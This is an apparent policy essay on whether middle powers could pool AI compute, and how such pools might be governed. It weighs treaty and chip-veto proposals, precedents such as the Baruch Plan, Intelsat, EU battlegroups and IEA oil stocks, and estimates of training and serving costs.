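*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a project led by the United States and shared with its allies and the main AI companies. The model is the F-35 fighter, for which allied countries paid part of the cost and received technology, contracts and aircraft according to their contributions. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance and train a trial model. If that went well, they would build larger data centres and merge rival Western projects into the joint one. The computers would be in the United States, and American agencies would be in charge of security.

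Belfield doesn't expect the United States to accept a system in which allies could outvote it. He thinks the US government would make the final decisions after informing or consulting the others, who could object ("voice") or leave ("exit"). This might still restrain the US somewhat. A joint project would have to share its training schedule and safety test results, so a president would find it harder to start something dangerous in secret. If the US tried to exclude its allies, they could threaten to put their chip machinery, researchers and electricity into their own project. Belfield calls such a project a distant second best and doubts that East Asian countries would risk losing American protection.

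His own example shows the limits of exit. Turkey was a partner in the F-35 and made more than 900 of its parts. In 2019, after Turkey bought a Russian air-defence system, the United States expelled it from the programme and found other suppliers. American officials delayed the final break to allow time to replace the parts, but they did not reverse the decision.

The treaty drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would constrain the United States much more, but by tying it to China. An Executive Council, initially made up of only these two countries, would decide by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical staff. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations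 would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could change these limits for thirty days without asking the council.

This would constrain both powers in the full sense, and each would have the other's inspectors in its data centres. Middle powers would have no vote unless the council admitted them, though it could invite them to its discussions. The drafters expect that the council might admit countries with special leverage over AI development, so a coalition that controlled chip supplies could perhaps bargain for a seat. The drafters acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

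A third design builds the veto into the chips. In *Part III* of a series on such hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips with a second processor in a tamper-resistant case. This processor would check what the chip was doing and block anything that broke the agreed rules. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, and a new set would need the digital signature of every major country or bloc in the agreement. Alternatively, each bloc could hold a licence key that the others' chips needed to keep running. Aarne and Petrie do not expect anyone to use such a veto often, but they think it would let countries that were falling behind demand that the leaders slow down or share their technology.

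A veto this strong would also let any one country lock every chip by refusing to sign new rules before the old ones expire, and it could use that threat to extract concessions from the others. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority, or even a single signatory, extend the old rules. Another option is to drop the unanimity requirement. If a new rule needs *k* of *n* votes, a country can block it alone only if it has more than *n* − *k* votes, and Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on having that many.

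They also worked out when two rival blocs would keep to an agreement of this kind. Let the value of keeping it be 1 and the value of winning an AI race be *V*. Let *d* be the probability that a race ends in catastrophe for both, and *w* the probability that the first to cheat wins the race if there is no catastrophe. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

*V*(1 − *d*)*w* < 1.

With *V* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, the agreement is stable if the first cheater has less than a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, the limit falls to 56 percent, so even a modest head start would make cheating worthwhile. The agreement therefore depends heavily on how much each government wants to win, which inspectors cannot measure.

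These chips would answer Stone's objection better than any voting rule, because the United States could not unlock them by phoning a senior official. It could still have unrestricted chips made, but that would take time and let the others respond. It would also have to agree to the system first. A coalition of chip suppliers might make that agreement a condition of sale, which would turn a chokepoint the coalition could use only once into a lasting veto. This would take as much resolve as joint pressure does, as well as technology that engineers have not yet shown can withstand a determined state.

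### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put atomic technology under international control. It had fewer than a dozen bombs at the time. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Any such plant under national control would be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to guess a government's intentions.

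Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, announced it at the United Nations on 14 June. An added provision said that violators would face certain punishment and that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

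The Soviet Union had reason to want the veto. Most UN members usually sided with the United States, so a majority vote could have become a legal basis for attacking the Soviet Union. The Americans replied that the Soviet Union could break the rules and block its own punishment with a veto. Acheson thought the quarrel unnecessary, because punishing a great power for a serious violation would mean war whatever the voting rule was.

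The order of steps was a deeper problem, because under each side's plan the other would have had to rely on trust during a dangerous period. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its bomb programme while the United States kept its weapons until the last stage. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

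In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The ten included Canada, Australia, Brazil and Mexico, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any version of the plan, because he already had a large bomb programme and didn't want foreign inspectors in the country. Any agreement would have required better terms on the veto and the timetable, but even those might not have been enough.

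The draft superintelligence treaty avoids the Baruch Plan's quarrel over vetoes by giving both powers one. The council could therefore never punish either of them, and each would have to enforce the treaty against the other. The treaty would take effect in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures. The order of these steps would be less dangerous if chips applied the same rules to both sides at the same moment, as long as neither side had a hidden stock of older chips.

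### Intelsat

The United States did share control of another new technology, the communications satellite. In 1964 it was far ahead of its allies, and together they founded Intelsat to run a single worldwide system. Its American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created two years earlier. The Europeans disliked the terms but accepted them on condition that they were temporary, and the members agreed to begin work on permanent ones within five years. Those talks opened in Washington in 1969 and produced a new agreement in 1971:

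| | 1964 agreement | 1971 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| American share | 61 percent, and never less than half | In proportion to use, falling to about a quarter by the early 1980s |
| Important decisions | American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four board members, or all but three of the members |
| Limit on American votes | None | 40 percent |
| Management | Comsat | Comsat under contract until 1979, then an international staff |
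| Separate systems | Members committed to a single global system | Allowed after consultation |

The United States gave up its majority, its control over management and its hope of a single system. At first it kept more than a third of the votes, enough to block most decisions unless nearly all the other members united against it. It lost that blocking share as other countries used the satellites more. Few leading states have agreed to give up so much formal power in an institution.

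The United States conceded partly because it needed its partners. Every international call by satellite required a ground station at each end, and foreign governments owned the stations at the other end of America's calls. They could also go elsewhere, since the Soviet Union was setting up a rival network and France and Germany were building their own satellite, Symphonie. The United States had also already achieved much of what it wanted, including a working global system built mostly by American companies.

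Even so, the concessions had limits. When American companies wanted to launch competing international satellites in the 1980s, most Intelsat members objected. In 1984 President Reagan declared that such systems were in the national interest, and the companies went ahead after the required consultations, as Stone would have predicted.

Intelsat is an encouraging precedent for including the powerful state, but its other members had two advantages that partners in an AI project might lack. First, the United States needed their ground stations, whereas an American AI developer can serve American customers without facilities abroad. Using foreign data centres would make the developer more dependent on partners, but only while it was short of computing power at home. Second, the Europeans gained from waiting, because by 1969 they had more traffic, more expertise and satellites of their own on the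 way. If Davidson is right that middle powers will lose leverage as AI improves, a promise to renegotiate in five years would help the United States more than its partners. The partners would need to secure vetoes at the start, while American companies still depend on their chips, machines and electricity.

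## How much computing power could be pooled, and how far it would go

The United States held 61 percent of Intelsat at its founding in 1964. Its share of the world's AI compute is larger, at about 75 percent in 2025 by Abecassis and colleagues' estimate, against 15 percent for China and 5 percent for the EU. In October 2025, the United States had chips amounting to 1,079,000 "H100 equivalents", China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries had 79,000 between them.

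The H100 is an AI chip Nvidia released in 2022. To total the computing power of chips of different makes and ages, analysts convert each chip into the number of H100s that would do the same arithmetic per second, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. This conversion doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, which also affect how useful a chip is.

### What the shares measure

These figures come from a list of large computing clusters kept by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. The three groups add up to 1.39 million H100 equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the list probably covers less than a tenth of it. Percentages from such a sample can still be about right, but the chip counts are far too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese numbers in particular are lower bounds.

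Epoch AI later estimated that smugglers had probably brought roughly 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, nearly nine times the number on the list. The American count seems too low by a similar factor. If the same is true of the other G7 countries, they have perhaps 800,000 H100 equivalents, which is much more useful than 79,000 but still about 5 percent of the world's compute.

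The shares also depend on what analysts count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate from October 2026 that uses customs records to work out where chips ended up, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* sorts them by owner:

| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of listed clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10%, half of it in the EU |
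| Destination of chips since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Owner, end of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips | At most 24%, including other American owners |

Who owns the chips matters most for a pool. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised their combined share of AI computing power from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of their data centres are in Europe and Asia. Host governments can tax or regulate these data centres, but they can't commit the chips to a pool unless they rent or seize them.

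*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, because companies rent out computing power over the internet. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, sought in talks to rent clusters of at least 8,000 chips from a European data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Those chips would count as European even while they ran a Chinese model.

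Europe's position is unlikely to improve soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that on its current path Europe will have about 5 percent of global compute in 2031, compared with 15 percent for China and 11 percent for all other countries except the United States. A pool of every country except the United States and China would therefore have about 16 percent, slightly more than China. But it would have to include India, Brazil and the Gulf states as well as Europe's usual partners, and American companies would own many of the data centres.

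### What governments could contribute

EuroHPC is the closest thing to an existing pool of compute. More than thirty countries belong to it, including all the EU members, Britain, Norway and Turkey. Canada joined in October 2026. Its budget for 2021 to 2027 is about €7 billion, which also has to pay for ordinary scientific computing.

Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as one H100. France's Alice Recoque, planned for 2026, is in the same class. Climate modellers, physicists and other scientists share these machines, so a large AI project would have to displace them or wait its turn.

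The EU's planned gigafactories would be much bigger. Abecassis and colleagues expected five of them by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips, but that date now looks too early. The EU opened the tender only in July 2026, with bids due on 12 November. If a large data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, as Leicht estimates, a site approved in early 2027 would open in the second half of 2028 or later.

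Japan could add the Nvidia cluster planned for Noetra, though Noetra wants it for robot models and might be unwilling to give it up for months at a time. Canada's main contribution would probably be money and electricity.

On paper, JUPITER and the five gigafactories would have at least 524,000 chips. The gigafactories would use newer chips than JUPITER's. If each newer chip did the work of four H100s, the gigafactories would have the computing power of 2 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives the same figure for the chips that Broadcom, which supplies Google, shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

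Any pool would also have to keep buying compute to maintain its share. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, a pool that held 3 percent of the total and bought nothing for a year would be left with 0.9 percent.

The difference in spending is just as large. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five big American companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. The €20 billion or so that the EU has committed to AI computing would cover about eleven days of the American spending.

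This comparison understates what the pool could do. Epoch AI found that the leading developers use only a minority of the world's AI compute. To train a frontier model, the pool would have to match the compute available to one company, without counting the chips used for advertising or ordinary cloud customers.

### One training run

A training run needs a certain number of calculations, *C*. If a project has *N* chips and each completes *r* useful calculations a second, the run lasts

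*t* = *C* / (*N* × *r*).

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision that AI training uses. In practice, more than half of that capacity goes unused while the chip waits for data from memory or other chips, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a realistic rate. At that rate, JUPITER's 24,000 chips would need about 120 days for a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, and a site with 100,000 similar chips would need about 29 days.

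In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and that many took considerably fewer (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). By those figures, a publicly owned computer in Germany was already powerful enough to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models in four months or less each.

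This is the best evidence so far for joint development. Leicht's $500 billion plan and the CERN for AI proposal both assume that a pool must first build enormous data centres, which may be unnecessary for a single run.

Kaplan's "most" might not include the models that matter. In a LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, the models at issue in June, having used more than 10²⁶. If, as an illustrative guess, Mythos 5 took five times that amount, JUPITER would need twenty months to match it and a site with 100,000 chips would need five.

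The disclosure also makes oversight harder. backslashN worried that treaties which rely on watching large clusters will work less well if developers can train frontier models on smaller ones. Training on smaller clusters would make a secret model easier to hide, even as it makes a joint one more affordable.

### What one run leaves out

A run of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Anthropic spent far more, $8.9 billion, on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). Of that, 27 percent went on serving paying customers and the other 73 percent, about $6.5 billion, on training, research, free users and other purposes.

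That $6.5 billion would have paid for more than forty training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in six months, and Anthropic released far fewer models than that. Some of the difference went on serving free users. Much of the rest probably went on experiments, because researchers try out ideas on small models, repeat the promising ones at a larger scale, and discard most of them. They also abandon runs that go wrong. The compute figure for a finished model leaves out these experiments and abandoned runs.

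Anthropic's compute spending is also rising very quickly, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that quarter's rate, the €30–35 billion that Petropoulos and colleagues want for the first three years of their CERN for AI would last about a year.

A pool would probably need more compute than Anthropic to get the same result, because it would lack some of Anthropic's methods. Kaplan attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors (IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

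How much more computing a pool with older methods would need depends on how fast methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a pool whose methods were a year out of date would need 6 × 10²⁶ calculations to match a model that took Anthropic 10²⁶. Those would take JUPITER two years, or 100,000 chips about six months.

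The same progress also helps a pool that is willing to lag behind the leaders. Once the better methods become known, the compute needed to reproduce last year's model falls by the same factor of six, and JUPITER could do it in about twenty days. The fall may be even steeper. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and found that the amount needed fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. A commenter replied that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, produced most of that result. The reply seems right about the frontier of efficient training, but the relevant measure for a lagging pool is the compute needed to catch up with the models that actually exist, including the wasteful ones.

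There is also some evidence that small projects can do well without much compute. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from an American nonprofit, matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to carefully selected training data. However, these tests don't cover everything people use frontier models for.

### Serving everyone at once

Abecassis and colleagues suggest that each member run the joint model for its own users, which is sensible in normal times. But if the pool exists to protect its members from a cut-off, they would all need the joint model on the same day, and most of them would have been using American models on American companies' chips until then.

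If the pool had a model with 2 trillion parameters, the size at which China's draft export controls begin, the weights would fill 2,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so one working copy would need at least 25 H100s. JUPITER could hold fewer than a thousand copies. If each copy handled 200 requests at once, the whole machine could answer fewer than 200,000 requests at a time for an EU of about 450 million people, and it would have to stop training models to do so.

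These numbers are rough. Smaller models need much less memory, and members could reserve the machine for hospitals, power grids and other essential services. But the calculation suggests that, to protect its members against a cut-off, a pool may need spare chips for running models more than it needs a record-breaking training cluster. None of the proposals covers this spare capacity in much detail. Governments could secure it through ordinary contracts, paying European- or Japanese-owned data centres to give essential services priority in an emergency.

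Open-weight models need the same reserve. A country that had rented all its computing from American cloud companies would have nowhere to run them.

### American chips

Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI. Abecassis and colleagues say in a footnote that their plan assumes continued access to hardware sold mostly by American companies.

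China can't yet replace US suppliers of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. A middle power that turned to Huawei would join a long queue of Chinese customers.

The United States already sets conditions on how foreigners use advanced chips. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes a rule of 19 November that requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a certain amount of compute. The rule treats linked data centres as one, so a pool that connected its sites would have to add up the compute it gave Chinese companies at all of them, even if the United States had no dispute with the pool.

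If chip sales to a pool stopped, the chips it had already installed would keep working. The pool could finish a training run and keep serving its users, but it would fall further behind the leaders with each new generation of chips.

### Sites in several countries

Training is hard to spread over long distances because the chips have to repeatedly combine their results. Each group of chips works through a different batch of data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups then combine their changes before any of them starts on the next batch. Very fast links make this exchange quick inside a data centre, but between countries it can take longer than the calculation.

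The EU's EUROPA model is planned to have at least 400 billion parameters. For a model with 400 billion, at two bytes per parameter, each exchange involves about 800 gigabytes and takes 16 seconds over a link that carries 400 gigabits a second. If the chips process each batch in 10 seconds and then wait for the exchange, they will be idle more than 60 percent of the time.

The usual remedy is for sites to exchange changes less often. In DiLoCo, a method researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 batches before the sites combine their results. In the example, waiting would then take up less than 1 percent of the time. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the public evidence that this does little harm comes mostly from models far smaller than the leading ones. If sites use different makes of chip, engineers also have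 to write and test the software for each make.

Governments have begun working on this. Abecassis and colleagues mention a collaboration between GENCI, which runs France's national supercomputing, and the University of Bristol, in which each centre keeps control of its own data and machines while contributing to a shared model. The arrangement would suit countries that don't want to send medical or government data abroad. The collaboration is still a long way from training a frontier model.

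A pool could avoid some of the difficulty by dividing up the work of *reinforcement learning*, which follows the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the developers reinforce whatever succeeds. Separate sites can generate and check those attempts with much less communication. This stage can also add a lot of ability. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of abilities.

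A pool might therefore download an open-weight model, skip most of the compute-heavy first stage of training, and use its compute to improve the model for its members' needs. Brookings also favours adapting open models, and Kaplan's data suggest that this might make better use of scattered machines. The members would still have to trust a Chinese or American model, with no guarantee that anyone would publish the next one.

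### How near is near enough

Estimates of what Europe would have to pay to catch up differ widely. In *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, Keynes mentions a figure of about €800 billion over three years and suggests that catching up is unrealistic. The CERN for AI budget is less than a twentieth of that figure. Part of the disagreement is about costs, but much of it is about how far behind the frontier a model can be and still do its job.

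The best free models are some months behind the leading ones. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that open-weight models lag by more than six months, but by only three for certain abilities. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average lag of about seven months for Chinese models and suggests adding two, because American companies hold back their best models for a while before release. A joint model would normally have to be better than the best free model to add much protection.

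ChinaTalk also reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that can be used to guess how a pool would compare with the leading developers. The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, and on past trends that alone should put them 13 months ahead. The think tank attributes the smaller actual lead to Chinese distillation of American models, which it thinks cuts the lead by about six and a half months.

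Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth about three and a quarter months. The CERN for AI plan would have roughly a third of what Anthropic was spending on compute in late 2026. If both got the same amount of compute per dollar, the pool would be about five months behind, a little closer than the Chinese models. But if Anthropic's spending quadrupled over the next year and the pool's stayed the same, the gap would grow to nearly twelve months.

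Five months is an optimistic starting point because the calculation assumes that the pool's methods and staff are as good as Anthropic's. The growth of the gap is more informative. A pool with a fixed budget would fall about six and a half months further behind each year that its rival quadrupled spending. Followers can make up some of this by waiting. According to an article in ChinaTalk, datasets and training tasks often become much cheaper within months, and news of successful techniques spreads. Chinese companies have also copied from American models in ways that a public European or Canadian project could hardly adopt openly.

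Copying may be getting harder for everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the material available to copiers by 90 to 99 percent. ChinaTalk expects people to find ways around this, especially in programming, where users can see the finished code and test it. If the safeguards hold, the lag of open-weight models could grow from seven months towards thirteen. Middle powers would then gain less from falling back on free open-weight models and more from a joint model, although the joint model would be harder to build.

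How much a lag of several months matters depends on what members need the model for. A hospital that uses AI to draft letters and schedule operations could switch to last spring's model with some inconvenience. A cybersecurity agency would be at greater risk, because an attacker with a newer model might find flaws that the agency's model misses. According to Heffernan, a joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, one of the best open-weight models of 2026, was significantly weaker at cybersecurity than the latest American models. Yet in Anthropic's own tests in June, an earlier Kimi model matched Fable 5 on the disputed flaws. The lag probably matters little for common flaws and a great deal for discoveries such as December's cryptographic weaknesses.

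A pool meant only to keep its members' essential services running could therefore start now, with open-weight models and enough reserved chips to run them. If members want to resist American demands by switching suppliers, the joint model would have to be good enough for their companies to use every day. On present budgets, that looks possible only for a short time after launch. To match the leaders in cybersecurity or AI research, the pool would need a budget closer to Leicht's and would have to keep raising it.

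### What would settle it

Anthropic could resolve the largest uncertainty by publishing the total compute used to develop Mythos 5, including experiments and failed runs. If the total was ten times that of a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a site with 100,000 H100-class chips could do the same amount of computation in about ten months. If it was a hundred times that run, five such sites would need about nineteen months, and by then Anthropic would have released several newer models.

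As a test, EuroHPC could give one team the whole of JUPITER for four months and compare the resulting model with the best open-weight model of that date. A poor result would suggest that Europe lacks methods and experienced staff more than it lacks chips, and that the gigafactories won't solve its main problem. If the team then repeated the run across JUPITER and Alice Recoque, the result would show how much ability a model loses when it is trained on chips in two countries. Any government could also have a hospital group or a water company run for a week on an open-weight model, without American services, and record what stopped working.

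## When pooled troops, oil, money and vaccines were used, and when they were not

JUPITER could help in a cut-off only if the governments that share it agreed to interrupt their scientists' work and let hospitals and power grids use the machine. No AI pool has yet faced that decision. But governments have pooled other resources for emergencies since the 1940s, and their record is evidence about *p*, the probability that a pool acts when its members need it.

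### The EU's battlegroups

In June 2004 the EU's governments decided to create *battlegroups*, multinational units of 1,500 soldiers that could deploy within five to ten days. Two units would be on standby at a time, and other countries would take over every six months. The system became fully operational in 2007. *From EU Battlegroups to Rapid Deployment Capacity* (Meyer, van Osch and Reykers, 2024) found that the EU had never used a battlegroup, despite several opportunities.

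The idea came from a successful EU mission in eastern Congo. The UN Security Council authorised an emergency force there on 30 May 2003, and the EU launched one 13 days later. France led it, and twelve countries supplied 1,800 troops. Planning papers from 2004 treated 1,500 soldiers as the minimum for such a mission. They also argued for keeping more than two units on standby, in case two crises came at once or a government vetoed the use of a unit. The governments instead made 1,500 soldiers and two units the maximums.

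The first missed occasion was also in Congo, where the UN wanted a European force in late 2008 until its own reinforcements arrived. Bruxelles2 (2015) lists this among three occasions in six years when European officials considered sending a battlegroup and then decided against it. Britain, which had one of the two battlegroups then on standby, was among the governments that opposed sending one to Congo. In 2011 the EU prepared a force to protect aid deliveries in Libya if the UN asked for it, but the UN never did. Meyer and colleagues also count as missed occasions the violence in 2011 after Côte d'Ivoire's election and the insurgency in Mali in 2013. Mali's government asked France for help on 10 January 2013, and French forces attacked the next day.

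The Central African Republic is the clearest case, because the EU did decide to send soldiers there. EU ministers agreed on 20 January 2014 to help French and African troops protect civilians. Rather than send the battlegroup that was supposed to be ready in ten days, they assembled a new force of about 700 soldiers from whichever countries would volunteer. The new force took 146 days to reach full strength.

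Deploying an EU battlegroup requires a unanimous decision by the member governments, according to *EU Battlegroups*, a page by Eurocorps, a multinational headquarters that has led some of the units. The countries that send soldiers also pay most of the costs, as EA WorldView points out. Suppose a mission would cost €90 million and be worth €5 million to each of 27 members, or €135 million in all. If three countries were on standby and paid €30 million each, each would lose €25 million by going and could veto the mission to avoid that loss. If all 27 shared the bill equally, each would pay about €3.3 million and gain about €1.7 million overall.

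France wanted more common funding for this reason, and Britain resisted it. At a review in 2014, opponents of common funding argued that money was a side issue because most governments did not want to fight in Africa. Meyer and colleagues also think political reluctance was the main cause. Many governments regarded Mali and the Central African Republic as French problems, and France could act without their help. Leaders were also unwilling to embarrass colleagues who failed to deliver. Sharing the costs would probably have helped persuade undecided countries, but it could not have given the others an interest in the mission.

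The pool also shrank as it went unused. Gaps appeared in the standby roster from 2012, and in June 2022 officials had no battlegroup scheduled for the second half of 2023.

On 20 May 2025 the EU declared the successor to its battlegroups, the Rapid Deployment Capacity, operational. The new force is built around modified battlegroups and can have up to 5,000 troops. OSW's *The EU Rapid Deployment Capacity* (2024) explains that the reform was also meant to supply the air transport and reconnaissance that the old units lacked. The EU has held live exercises in Spain, Germany and Hungary, according to EEAS's *Common Security and Defence Policy*. But the reform kept the requirement for unanimity on any deployment, and several governments oppose sending the force to Ukraine even to uphold a ceasefire (Army Recognition's *EU declares its rapid reaction force operational for international crisis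 response*).

### Troops for the United Nations

The UN Charter of 1945 provided for a much larger pool. Under Article 43, every member promised to make armed forces available to the Security Council, on terms that each would negotiate with the Council "as soon as possible". Military chiefs from the five permanent members reported in April 1947 that they could not agree on the general terms. The Soviet Union wanted all five to supply the same numbers of ships, aircraft and soldiers. The others wanted contributions to be comparable overall, so that a naval power could send mostly ships. Under the Soviet proposal, the country with the least to offer of each type would have limited how much of it the other four could supply. No country has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement.

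The UN therefore borrows troops separately for each mission. In the early 1990s it began keeping a register of units that governments said they could provide at short notice. These standby arrangements were soon tested in Rwanda.

The genocide of Rwanda's Tutsi minority began on 7 April 1994, when the UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country. Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers that day, and Belgium then withdrew the rest of its contingent. On 21 April the Security Council cut the force to 270. On 17 May it authorised 5,500 troops. Nineteen governments had soldiers on the standby register at the time. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali later reported that none of them agreed to contribute.

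Other countries did make offers, but most came with conditions. According to a UN account on vLex, no government with the necessary capacity offered fully trained and equipped units, and Boutros-Ghali expected full deployment to take three months. Governments argued about who would pay and who would supply equipment, according to the Holocaust Memorial Day Trust's *The International response*. American and UN officials spent weeks negotiating the lease of 50 armoured vehicles. Rwandan rebels took the capital on 4 July and had defeated the government by mid-July, but the UN force did not reach its authorised strength until October.

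The UN's own inquiry (available on ReliefWeb) blamed member states' persistent lack of political will, along with a lack of resources. A willing state could move quickly. In June, French troops entered Rwanda the day after the Security Council authorised a French operation. Critics say the operation let many of the killers escape. France had been an ally of the government that organised the genocide, which suggests that a state that can act at once may have its own reasons for going.

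Laegreid observes that the register gave UN staff a better idea of which troops they might get, but did not guarantee that governments would commit any. An AI pool that only listed national computers, each still under its government's control, would have the same weakness.

Seven countries created the Standby High-Readiness Brigade (SHIRBRIG) in 1996 on Denmark's initiative. Its members trained together and shared a permanent planning staff near Copenhagen. The brigade was to start new peacekeeping missions and hand them over to other troops within six months, according to the Government of Canada's *United Nations Mission in Ethiopia and Eritrea (UNMEE)*.

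The brigade's first mission followed a border war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. On 15 September 2000 the Security Council authorised up to 4,200 troops to monitor the ceasefire. The Dutch government agreed on 13 October to send a marine battalion with four transport helicopters and a field hospital (Dutch Ministry of Defence's *The Dutch contribution to United Nations Mission in Ethiopia and Eritrea (UNMEE)*). Canada's 450 soldiers began to arrive in late December, more than three months after the Council's decision, although the UN was aiming for 30 days (CDiSS Commentary's *Peacekeeping Operations*).

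Canada's defence department says the brigade was vital because it allowed the mission to start quickly while conditions favoured peace (Government of Canada's *Operation ECLIPSE*). Canada was judging its own work, but the brigade did supply what the register had failed to supply in 1994. The mission was also far easier to accept, because both countries had stopped fighting in June and wanted peacekeepers, and contributors knew they could leave after six months. Each government still decided for itself whether to take part, so the brigade might well not have deployed in a case like Rwanda.

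SHIRBRIG's members ended its operations on 30 June 2009. In their statement, SHIRBRIG (2008), they mentioned their other military commitments and said other forums were now better placed to support the UN. Koops (2011), in *Das Ende der multinationalen UN-Eingreiftruppe (SHIRBRIG)*, calls the brigade the most successful attempt so far to approach the ideal of a UN army, and blames institutional, structural and political problems for its failure. Koops had advised the brigade's commander during its last months on lessons learned.

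### Emergency oil stocks

Governments have used their pooled oil much more readily. In October 1973 Arab producers cut output and stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands because both supported Israel. Sixteen industrial countries responded in 1974 by founding the International Energy Agency (IEA), which now has 32 members. Each member that is a net importer must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports (IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*). Governments, special agencies and companies own the oil, which is kept in the members' own countries or in storage they have arranged abroad. The members share only the duty to hold it and a procedure for deciding when to release it.

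Under the founding treaty, if the members lose 7 percent of their oil supply, emergency sharing starts unless a special majority votes to stop it. In practice, members have released stocks under more flexible arrangements, which let them respond to smaller losses but require them to agree first. The agency's staff estimate how much oil the market has lost, and its director consults senior energy officials from the member governments. IEA (2011) says this consultation can take as little as 24 hours.

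| Year | Cause | Time from the start of the crisis to the decision | Oil offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Gulf War | 168 days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, on the day the air war began | Up to 2.5 million barrels a day, including savings in demand |
| 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 4 days | 60 million barrels |
| 2011 | Libyan civil war | About 4 months | 60 million barrels |
| 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 5 days, then 36 days for a second release | 62.7 million, then 120 million barrels |
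| 2026 | Disruption of the Strait of Hormuz | 11 days | 400 million barrels |

These volumes are the amounts offered, and buyers don't always buy all of what is offered. In 1991 the United States offered almost 34 million barrels from its reserve and sold about 17 million.

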